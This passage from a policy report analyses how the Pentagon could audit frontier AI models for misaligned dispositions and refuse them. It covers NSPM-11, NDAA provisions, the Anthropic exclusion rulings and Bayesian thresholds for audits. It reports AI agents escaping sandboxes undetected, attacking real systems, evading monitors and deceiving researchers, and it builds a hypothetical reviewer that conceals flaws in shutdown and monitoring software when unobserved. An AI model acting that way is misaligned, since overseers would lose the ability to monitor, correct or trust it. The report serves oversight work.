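A military test team could therefore start with scenario tests and prompt-based audits. It could write scenarios about work that a commercial laboratory is unlikely to know well, such as ranking targets or reviewing the software that controls a weapon's boundary. It could also run several agents together and check whether seeing one agent cheat changes what the others do.

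Scenario tests need a secure place to run. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test designs before resuming most of its work. A defense team that gives an agent military tools would need at least the same precautions, so scenario tests cost more than a set of questions.

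The team could do more if the department wrote access to training data and weights into the contract, as its manual on testing AI already encourages for other kinds of model. A vendor that refuses to hand over weights might still let testers examine a model on its premises, as OpenAI did with METR. The vendor could also run the department's scenarios itself and provide the model's unedited reasoning and the readings of any internal monitors it has.

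Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report how much complex reasoning their models' designs allow outside the written text, and have outsiders verify those reports. The Pentagon could require the reports by contract even if companies did not publish them. A test team would then know how much to trust a model's written reasoning when it shows no sign of misalignment.

Access is of limited use unless people have time to use it. METR's investigators first had only two days at OpenAI, though the company later invited them back twice. According to the LessWrong discussion, they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at list prices and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts. One of these models had played a small part in the attack. One AI analyst's account of an agent's deceptive action was substantially misleading because it did not make clear that the action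 was malicious.

A defense team would face the same problem if it used a vendor's model to check that vendor's other models. It could reduce the risk by also using a second company's model and having people read a random sample of transcripts. DOT&E has only about 45 authorized civilian positions, so the Pentagon would probably have to hire outside specialists to do this for each new frontier model.

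### What civilian evaluators can pass on

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main civilian office for testing frontier models. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* listed among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be CAISI under a new name.

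NIST has published a review of agents cheating in capability tests. An AI tool searched past transcripts for signs of cheating, such as agents using information they would not have in the real job, and people checked each successful case it reported. NIST warns that its figures count what the tool detected and are not an absolute measure of any model's behavior. The technique may be more valuable than the figures, since the Pentagon could use it on its own transcripts.

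NIST also has a newer platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its grades could replace some of the vendor scores the department now depends on, but they would still measure models' performance, not their goals.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a separate, classified system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security officials are to develop benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks developers, who participate voluntarily, for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners".

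The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and makes the final decision about which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves no outside party to catch mistakes, and proposes that independent, federally funded research centers assess the models. Several of these centers already work for the Pentagon on AI or cybersecurity and do not depend on AI developers for funding. They could also conduct alignment audits if assigned to do so.

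The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so it could share its findings with the department's buyers without another department's permission. The buyers might learn, for example, that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into networks. From this they could judge how much damage the model could do if it were misaligned, but not whether it was.

Early access might be more useful than the benchmark result. Under Hegseth's strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy a model within 30 days of its public release. If a developer gave the NSA a model 30 days before releasing it to partners, testers could have about 60 days before deployment, or more if the public release came after the partner release. However, the order provides early access for assessing cyber capabilities, and the department would need the developer's agreement to use it for anything else.

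Secrecy also limits what evaluators can pass on. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House did not publicly release its framework for evaluating frontier AI. Officials with clearance may be able to read it, but a contracting officer who receives only the words "covered frontier model" would not learn how the testers reached that result. The officer would need the transcripts, the version tested and a list of the situations the testers tried.

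AISI publishes more about models' dispositions than these American programs do, and it tests some American models before their release. The Pentagon can take test scenarios from AISI's public reports and learn of faults it should look for. But AISI chooses its tests for its own purposes and may not test the version that the Pentagon buys.

### Models tuned for military use

A laboratory may retrain a commercial model for the armed forces, for example to teach it military vocabulary or to stop it from refusing to discuss weapons. The retrained model needs new tests of its dispositions, because training on one subject can change behavior on others, as the experiment with poisonous recipes showed.

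Reducing refusals could be particularly risky. In AISI's sandbox experiment, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs, partly because it refused to try in 64 percent of them. When it did try, it escaped undetected about 45 percent of the time. If a military version refused in only 10 percent of runs and succeeded as often when it tried, it would escape undetected in about 40 percent of all runs (0.90 × 0.45), even though its ability to escape had not changed. This is only an illustration, since training a model to discuss weapons might not affect whether it refuses to escape from a sandbox.

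Test results for the commercial version would still be useful. If it cheats on a certain kind of task, testers should try that kind of task with the military version, which probably shares most of its training. If the commercial version behaves well, testers can infer less about the military version, because its additional training may have introduced faults.

The simplest way to compare the commercial and military versions of a model is to give both the same scenarios. Suppose the commercial version misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs and the military version in 25. If the two were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise less than 2 percent of the time. Testers would have good reason to ask the laboratory what it changed.

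A model's behavior can also change without retraining. The department might give it new instructions, connect it to a targeting database or place it among other agents. On an isolated classified network, a laboratory might be unable to run the monitors that watch how its commercial customers use the model. Testers should therefore examine the complete system as users will receive it, including its instructions, tools and monitors.

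## Rules under which an official could refuse a model for its dispositions

Suppose a test team's audit shows that the misaligned model used to review software doesn't report flaws in programs that monitor AI systems or shut them down. An official would need a rule to cite to refuse the model for this reason. If the model were part of an autonomous weapon, the senior officials who review such weapons could withhold their approval. For other uses, the closest thing to a standard for dispositions is in NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI.

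### What NSPM-11 requires of a model

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump required the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to provide "assurance" that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within law and policy. The memorandum defines all four standards.

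| Standard | Short definition | Would the misaligned reviewer fail it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Not if the requirement is 80 percent recall, since it scores 81 |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Probably, since its recall falls from 100 percent to zero on monitoring software |
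| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed | Perhaps, since users cannot see the flaws it leaves out |
| Steerability | People can shape its "internal behavior" to pursue "a given set of objectives" | Open to argument |

Robustness may be the easiest of the four to cite, because the official would only have to show that the reviewer's performance collapses in one kind of case, without proving anything about its aims. The program's managers could not reply that they never meant the reviewer to check monitoring software, since the definition includes circumstances outside the intended ones. They could, however, reply that the memorandum doesn't set a minimum level of performance. A scheming reviewer that did well in every test would also appear robust.

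Controllability depends on the people and tools around a model as much as on the model. The definition of controllability includes monitoring, so AISI's finding that recent models evade monitors more often is relevant to this standard, whatever those models' aims are.

The wording of the duty weakens it, because a laboratory could argue that it designed its model to be steerable even if the model turned out not to be. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports a stricter reading, because it describes the duty as assuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. But the fact sheet only summarizes the memorandum.

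Second, the memorandum requires rigorous testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. That list omits steerability, robustness and controllability. Officials must assure that a model is steerable, but the sentence on testing does not require them to test for it.

The duty also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would cover a laboratory that could switch off the reviewer remotely, but it does not cover a reviewer that does worse work because of its own disposition, since a model is neither a company nor, in any ordinary sense, an adversary.

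Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasizes "the right things" about testing, steerability and controllability.

### Whether a model with its own aims is steerable

There is a straightforward case that a misaligned model fails the steerability standard, because it pursues objectives other than the ones its users gave it. The phrase "internal behavior" also suggests that good outputs are not enough. If a model gives correct answers only because it expects someone to check them, its outputs match the objectives it was given, but the process that produces them does not.

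The case against this reading is that steerability is an ability that belongs to the people who shape the model. A car with its wheels turned to the left is still steerable. Likewise, if a laboratory could retrain the misaligned reviewer in a week, the reviewer would meet the standard even while it was leaving out flaws.

The experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden aim, which led it to add chocolate to recipes, suggests that a steerable model isn't necessarily aligned. No one should buy that model, yet it was highly steerable by the memorandum's definition, because the researchers chose an objective and successfully shaped the model to pursue it.

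It is also unclear who must have the ability. If the government must have it, most closed models might fail, because the vendor keeps the weights and the government can shape the model only through instructions. Trump is very unlikely to have intended that, because the same memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available without delay. If the vendor must have it, officials have to rely on the vendor to say what it can do.

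The second reading fits the word "ability" better, so evidence of a bad disposition alone probably does not show that a model fails the standard. An official would have a much stronger case if someone had tried and failed to correct the disposition.

For example, the laboratory might retrain the reviewer to treat monitoring software like any other software. Testers could then give it monitoring programs containing 100 new flaws. They would state in the files for 50 of the flaws that a senior engineer will check every report, and suggest in the files for the other 50 that nobody will. If the reviewer found 48 flaws in the first group and 47 in the second, the retraining worked, and the official should consider accepting the new version.

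If the reviewer found 48 in the first group and 20 in the second, the laboratory had changed what the reviewer does when it expects a check, but had not reliably given it the intended objective. The official could then say that people had tried to shape the reviewer's internal behavior and could not. The official would not need a theory about the model's goals, and the argument applies under either reading of the definition.

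### Who would enforce the memorandum

The memorandum gives the assurance duty to the "national security enterprise" as a whole. Commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for lawful use, and agency heads must update their policies to match the memorandum. Unlike Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons, the memorandum does not name an official who must approve each model. A program manager could cite the steerability standard as a reason for a decision, but would need authority from another source to make it.

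The memorandum's only penalty is for companies. As far as the law allows, the defense secretary and other agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work that those companies do as subcontractors.

One misaligned version of a model would not be a pattern of conduct, especially if it surprised its developer. But an official could reasonably find a pattern if a laboratory learned about the reviewer's omissions, promised to fix them, and then delivered three more versions with the same fault.

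Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Testing is a permitted reason, so a test team could keep studying a model after the department had stopped using it for real work.

The memorandum creates no legal rights against the United States, so nobody outside the government can enforce the standard in court. For example, a rival vendor or a soldier could not sue under the memorandum to stop the department from accepting an unsteerable model.

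How officials apply the standard will depend on several documents. The policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, along with a classified annex and a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range. The standardized testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance were due by 3 October. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had to submit the testing methods to two White House officials for review.

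Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* predicts that the strategy and the testing methods will affect what agencies buy. As of early December 2026, the testing methods do not appear to be public. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum requires them to submit the methods but lets them keep some classified. For now, an official without access to any classified version has a definition of steerability but no official way to measure it.

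Agencies also had until 3 October to change their buying procedures so they could bring in the newest models quickly. If they met that deadline but the testing methods were late or incomplete, they may now be buying models faster without a common way to test them.

### What Congress has required

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two provisions that could eventually support a refusal. Section 1533 required the defense secretary to form a team by 1 June 2026 to assess AI models across the department. By June 2027, the team is supposed to produce a common framework for assessing the models the department uses or might use, covering matters such as performance, security and ethical use.

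Section 1535 required the department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI by 1 April 2026. The committee must consider how the department should evaluate and govern AI more advanced than today's systems, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and how people could override such systems. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

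The department missed the deadlines for setting up both bodies, as Kane and Chaudhry noted. Neither section gives anyone the power to reject a model. But if the assessment framework covered dispositions, an official could cite a failed assessment rather than a troubling report with no official standing. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive the duty to produce a framework, because that duty is set by statute, but it might be able to waive particular tests that the department chose to include in the framework.

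In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the department more evidence about models it already uses. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

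These companies would have to tell the department who has access to their models' weights and training, and report any theft or sabotage. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without being prompted, or showed other "concerning" behavior. This second requirement is unusually close to a duty to report signs of misalignment. A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report concerning behavior by a model after discovering that the issue was material.

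The senators seem to have in mind events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill would probably cover OpenAI, since its 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. If so, OpenAI would have had to tell the Pentagon what its agents had done, and buyers could have asked whether the models they were using had similar tendencies.

But the seven days begin only when the issue is known to be material, and the company would usually be the first to judge that. In March, an engineer might see the software reviewer skip a flaw, treat this as an ordinary error, and not recognize the pattern until September. If the company reported it within seven days of that recognition, the report would be on time, six months after the first sign. A company that never looked for such patterns would not learn of the issue, so it would have nothing to report.

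Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was accurate and complete. If a company released a new version the day after certifying, the Pentagon could deploy it within 30 days, as its AI strategy requires, and use it for about two months before the next certification.

As Vincent describes it, the bill concerns reporting and voluntary guidance, so an official would need another rule to stop using a model. The bill would still help the official make that decision, because a company would find it hard to dispute its own report that its model had acted without prompting. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill by early December.

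### A tendency in outputs as a contract term

The Pentagon already has a contracting rule that covers how a model tends to behave. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy. The memo carries out Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy.

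The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Tenaglia told acquisition leaders that compliance is mandatory.

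Both principles concern a model's dispositions, as Hegseth's "model objectivity" benchmarks do. The guidance therefore shows that a contract can specify how a model tends to behave, not only how well it performs, which removes one possible objection to refusing a misaligned model.

The truth-seeking principle might apply directly to the software reviewer. If a user asks whether a monitoring program contains security flaws, and the reviewer reports none although it has recognized one, its answer is not truthful. The laboratory could reply that the reviewer made a mistake. Testers could answer by showing that the reviewer finds the same flaw in a payroll program. The principle would also cover an office chatbot that leaves out the best evidence when asked for the case for replacing it.

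The neutrality principle is less useful because it bans only judgments that developers encode intentionally, and nobody intended the reviewer to leave anything out. A tendency to protect AI systems from shutdown also isn't partisan or ideological in the usual sense, though a lawyer might argue for a broader reading.

The department judges compliance mainly from what the contractor provides. Its buyers must get enough information to decide whether a model follows the principles. Tenaglia's memo supplies three templates: one for choosing how much transparency a purchase requires, one listing the documents vendors should submit with their bids, and one with contract language. Each part of the department can adapt the templates to the context and risk of a purchase.

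Harper notes that, under the guidance, the amount of information expected from a contractor depends on its place in the supply chain. The laboratory that trained a model can usually provide more than a company that resells it. Suppose the Army buys the software reviewer from a reseller, which got it from a cloud provider, which got it from the laboratory. The reseller might have only a published description of the model and the laboratory's rules for using it.

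This method can work for a bias the developer chose, because there may be written instructions telling the model what to say, but it works badly for an accidental disposition. The developer of the misaligned reviewer could submit every document it had, and none would mention monitoring software.

The department could adapt the templates fairly easily. It could require vendors to submit the results of any alignment audit, describe the scenarios they tried, and let government testers run new scenarios on the version to be delivered. It could then specify in the contract what would happen if the model failed. For now, the guidance shows that the department is willing to make a disposition a condition of purchase when the president considers it important.

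### The exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon removed a leading frontier model from its systems. Anthropic had licensed Claude to the department under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses by 27 February. The company refused, and on 3 March he formally determined that its products were a supply chain risk.

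He relied on two statutes, each of which lets the secretary exclude a supplier after determining in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic challenged the two actions in separate courts, so judges examined the department's reasons twice.

Judge Rita Lin set aside one of the actions on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that its behavior could drift. Testers can look for all three, but Lin found very little in the record to explain the basis for his concerns.

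According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the department and outside cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its responses with baselines and human answers. The department put nothing into the record about this testing or why it would fail to reveal hidden biases.

The rest of the evidence also suggests that no test of Claude led to the exclusion. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over usage terms, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and did not say that it was unsafe. The government's lawyers later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin found that a vendor's due diligence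 report in the record gave no evidence of the supposed risks.

Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, and the NSA had reportedly begun deploying it. If officials had found a dangerous disposition in Claude, they would presumably have been more cautious about a stronger model from the same laboratory.

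Anthropic did rely on test results in its side of the dispute. It told the department that, based on its training and testing of Claude, it did not consider the model safe for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Anthropic had the most evidence about Claude and used that evidence to argue for limits on the model's use, but the department treated those limits as the risk.

The dispute seems to have been about who decides how the military uses AI. The department may have had a worrying test result and kept it secret, but such a result would have helped its case, and it could have asked to show the judge classified evidence privately.

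### What the appeals court counted as a risk

The department won under the other statute in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where two of three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Their reasons come closer to a model's dispositions than Lin's account might suggest. The judges relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

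The judges counted Claude's training in values as one of three kinds of restriction that Anthropic uses. In effect, they treated a trained disposition to refuse certain tasks as part of a national security risk. The evidence came from the company's own statements and from incidents in use. In one incident, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that there was no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

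Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition of the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had argued that it could not alter a model after delivering it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use an old version forever.

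Whether this ruling could support refusing a misaligned model depends on the statute's wording. The statute requires a risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function. One could argue that a laboratory manipulates its model's design by deliberately training it, even if it did not foresee the result. The majority also held that a bad motive is unnecessary. But "so as to" normally implies that the person intended the effect. Anthropic did intend Claude to refuse certain tasks, but the reviewer's developer wanted the reviewer to report every flaw.

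Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". Lin read the other statute similarly, and its wording is even narrower because it requires an adversary. The three readings would probably lead to these results.

| Case | Lin's reading of the first statute | Majority's reading of the second | Henderson's reading of the second |
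|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign agent poisons a model's training data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A laboratory openly trains a model to refuse some military tasks | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Training accidentally produces a reviewer that leaves out flaws | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered |

The majority judges might go further than their written opinion. At the hearing in May, both suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If unpredictability were enough, the secretary could exclude a misaligned model without proving that it was misaligned, but he could also exclude a well-aligned one, so the rule would give officials no incentive to find out whether a model was misaligned.

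The statute is also broad for this purpose, because it lets the secretary exclude a supplier when the fault might be in only one version of one model. Milder measures against the misaligned reviewer include using an older version, having a second model check monitoring software, or keeping the reviewer away from such software. The secretary would have to determine that none was reasonably available. The majority did not apply that condition strictly in Claude's case. According to Bot Mutiny, it accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of the model.

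The full court may overturn the ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked it to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

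Technology companies dislike the uncertainty in the meantime. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, calls what the decision establishes "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The decision may make laboratories less willing to tell the department about the limits they train into their models or the faults they find in them, which is information a buyer needs to detect misalignment.

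### Declining to buy

The Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic without calling the company a security risk. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department used a rarely invoked statute instead of ordinary procurement channels. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude.

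The ordinary power to end a federal contract "for convenience" is probably the most practical way to refuse a misaligned model. Contracting officials can usually use it even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, though the government normally pays for work already done. An official could do this because of an alarming audit, without proving that the reviewer fails the steerability standard or that anyone manipulated it. The official could also decline to order the next version.

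The department argued that ordinary procurement powers would not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That role could matter for a misaligned model too, because a contractor might use the reviewer to check software it sells to the Pentagon. Lin replied that ordinary rules seem to provide ways to handle risky subcontractors, and that nothing in the record explained why those rules would not work.

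A model is easier to refuse before people depend on it. Vincent reported that in September, six months after Hegseth's determination, Michael told reporters the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 percent complete. It was still unfinished even though the secretary had wanted it. An official with less power and only an audit report as a reason would find it much harder to remove a model that thousands of people were using.

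An official's ordinary power to refuse a model has legal limits. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The order of events counted against the department, because Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and Michael's memo was dated 2 March, one business day later. An official who refuses a model for its dispositions would be legally safer if people who were not negotiating the contract completed the audit before the decision and included competing models.

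When several companies compete for a contract, the department must generally judge their bids by the criteria it announced. An official who cares about dispositions must therefore include them in those criteria. For example, the announcement could state that government testers will run each model through 500 unpublished scenarios, half of which suggest that nobody is watching, and that a large difference in behavior between the two halves will count against a bid. If the official learned of the reviewer's disposition only after the bids arrived, it might be too late to add this criterion, but the department could cancel the competition and start again with new criteria.

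## How strong the evidence for a refusal would have to be

An official who can reject a model still has to decide whether a worrying audit result justifies doing so. Audits miss some misaligned models and flag some sound ones. How much a result should change the official's mind depends partly on how common misalignment is among the models offered, and whether to act on it depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

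### What one audit result is worth

Suppose 5 percent of the models vendors offer the Pentagon are dangerously misaligned, and an audit flags 60 percent of the misaligned models and 10 percent of the sound ones (all three figures are illustrative). Among 1,000 models, 50 are misaligned, and the audit flags 30 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models. So 30 of the 125 flagged models (24 percent) are misaligned. Of the 875 that pass, 20 (about 2.3 percent) are misaligned.

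Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer. If p is the chance of misalignment before the audit, s is the share of misaligned models that the audit flags, and f is the share of sound models that it flags, then

chance after a flag = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%.

A flag multiplies the odds of misalignment by s/f, which is 6 here, while a clean result divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − s), or only 2.25. If one audit flags a model and a second, independent audit of the same quality clears it, the chance of misalignment is still about 12 percent, more than twice what it was before either audit.

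### Adding the stakes

A flagged model in this example is probably still aligned, but fielding it may still be unwise. Let B be the benefit of fielding a model and L the harm it would cause if it were misaligned, in the same units. The expected net benefit of fielding it is B − pL, where p is now the chance of misalignment after the audit. The official should therefore refuse when p exceeds B/L.

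| Harm compared with benefit | Refuse if the chance exceeds | Flagged model (24%) | Cleared model (2.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2B | 50% | Field | Field |
| L = 20B | 5% | Refuse | Field |
| L = 100B | 1% | Refuse | Refuse |

At L = 20B, fielding models is worthwhile only with the audit. Without it, fielding all 1,000 models would bring 1,000B in benefits and 50 × 20B, or 1,000B, in harm, which is no better than refusing them all. Fielding only the 875 that pass brings 875B in benefits and 400B in harm, a net gain of 475B.

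At L = 100B, the official should refuse even a model that the audit has cleared, so the audit doesn't change the decision. In this example, an audit affects the decision only if the harm would be between about 4 and 44 times the benefit.

A better audit could matter when the stakes are higher. If it still flagged 10 percent of sound models, it would have to catch about 83 percent of misaligned ones to bring the chance that a cleared model is misaligned below the 1 percent threshold. Three independent clean results from the weaker audit would lower that chance to about 0.5 percent. But audits that use similar scenarios tend to miss the same models, and three rounds would flag 27 percent of sound models at least once.

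### Inputs that nobody can measure

The benefit is probably the easiest number to estimate, because an office can compare its work with and without the model. Nobody can currently measure the share of frontier models that are dangerously misaligned. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one expert's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, but that is an opinion about AI in general, so an official could not use it as p for a particular model.

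Developers mostly rate risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). An official whose threshold is a 1 percent risk can't tell whether "low" is above or below it.

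The decision depends heavily on the share. If it is 1 percent instead of 5, a clean result leaves a chance of about 0.4 percent, and the official should field the model even at L = 100B. If it is 20 percent, a clean result leaves a chance of 10 percent, and the official should refuse even at L = 20B.

Nobody knows how often audits catch models that became misaligned by accident, because researchers have mostly tested audits on faults they planted themselves. Even finding past misconduct is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searching about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth, because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic discovered the fourth after gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned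 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Measuring false alarms requires models known to be sound, which nobody has. The harm from a misaligned model is also hard to estimate when the model has many uses, because every copy has the same disposition and they might all act on it at about the same time.

At L = 100B, a clean result from this audit justifies fielding the model only if fewer than about 2.2 percent of such models are misaligned. Officials may not know the true share, but they can still debate whether it is above or below 2.2 percent.

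### Who has to prove what

If the tester must show that a model is probably misaligned, the threshold for refusal is 50 percent, and the official has to accept even the flagged model. If the vendor must instead show at least a 99 percent chance that the model is sound, the official has to refuse even the cleared one. The first rule is appropriate when the harm would be about twice the benefit, and an office chatbot might be close to that case. The second is appropriate when the harm would be about 100 times the benefit, which might be close to the case for a munition.

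The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons puts the burden of proof on a weapon's supporters. For most other uses of a frontier model, the official who wants to refuse it has to make the case, often within the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows for deployment.

Vendors hold most of the evidence, which is a good reason to shift more of the burden of proof to them. Another is that if a model is acceptable until someone proves otherwise, a vendor that looks hard for misalignment can only hurt its own sales. But no vendor can now prove that a model has no bad disposition, so a rule that strictly required such proof would exclude every frontier model, and officials would soon get used to waiving it.

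Vendors may be unwilling to accept such a burden. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The department could adopt the legal distinction between having to produce evidence and having to persuade the judge. It could refuse any model whose vendor did not supply audit results, transcripts and access for testers, and weigh the evidence for the remaining models against the stakes. Military Standard 882E already does something similar for dangerous software, since it classifies unfinished analysis as a high risk.

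### What a safety case lacks

The vendor could present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The safety case might claim that the munition will never strike outside its 100 square kilometres. The supporting claims would be that a separate program cuts the motor at the boundary, that the model cannot alter that program, and that jamming cannot corrupt the munition's position readings. Engineers can test each of these claims, and none depends on what the model is disposed to do.

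A safety case for dispositions is much harder to make because it has to cover circumstances that nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most developed public attempts. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models probably have no strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about will probably cause little harm, and that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.

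Anthropic gives four grounds for the last of these claims: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. It judges that each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely".

How much the combination adds depends on whether the grounds are independent. If each is three times as likely to hold for a sound model as for a misaligned one, four independent grounds would reduce the chance of misalignment from 5 percent to about 0.06 percent. But if all four rely on the assumption that tests would have exposed a misaligned model, together they may provide little more evidence than one, which would reduce the chance only to about 1.7 percent. At L = 100B, the official should field the model in the first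 case and refuse it in the second.

Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The misaligned software reviewer has this context-specific kind of misalignment. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which is not an independent check on Claude's own dispositions.

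A safety case also applies only to its stated use. Much of Anthropic's argument concerns models used inside the company, where its staff can monitor them and block their actions. The Pentagon would need a separate case for a model that ranks targets on an isolated network.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly verify such arguments yet. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing claims too imprecise to confirm or refute.

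### The model that OpenAI shelved

A developer has already refused to release a model because of how it behaved in alignment tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Tests reportedly found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, where those faults matter most.

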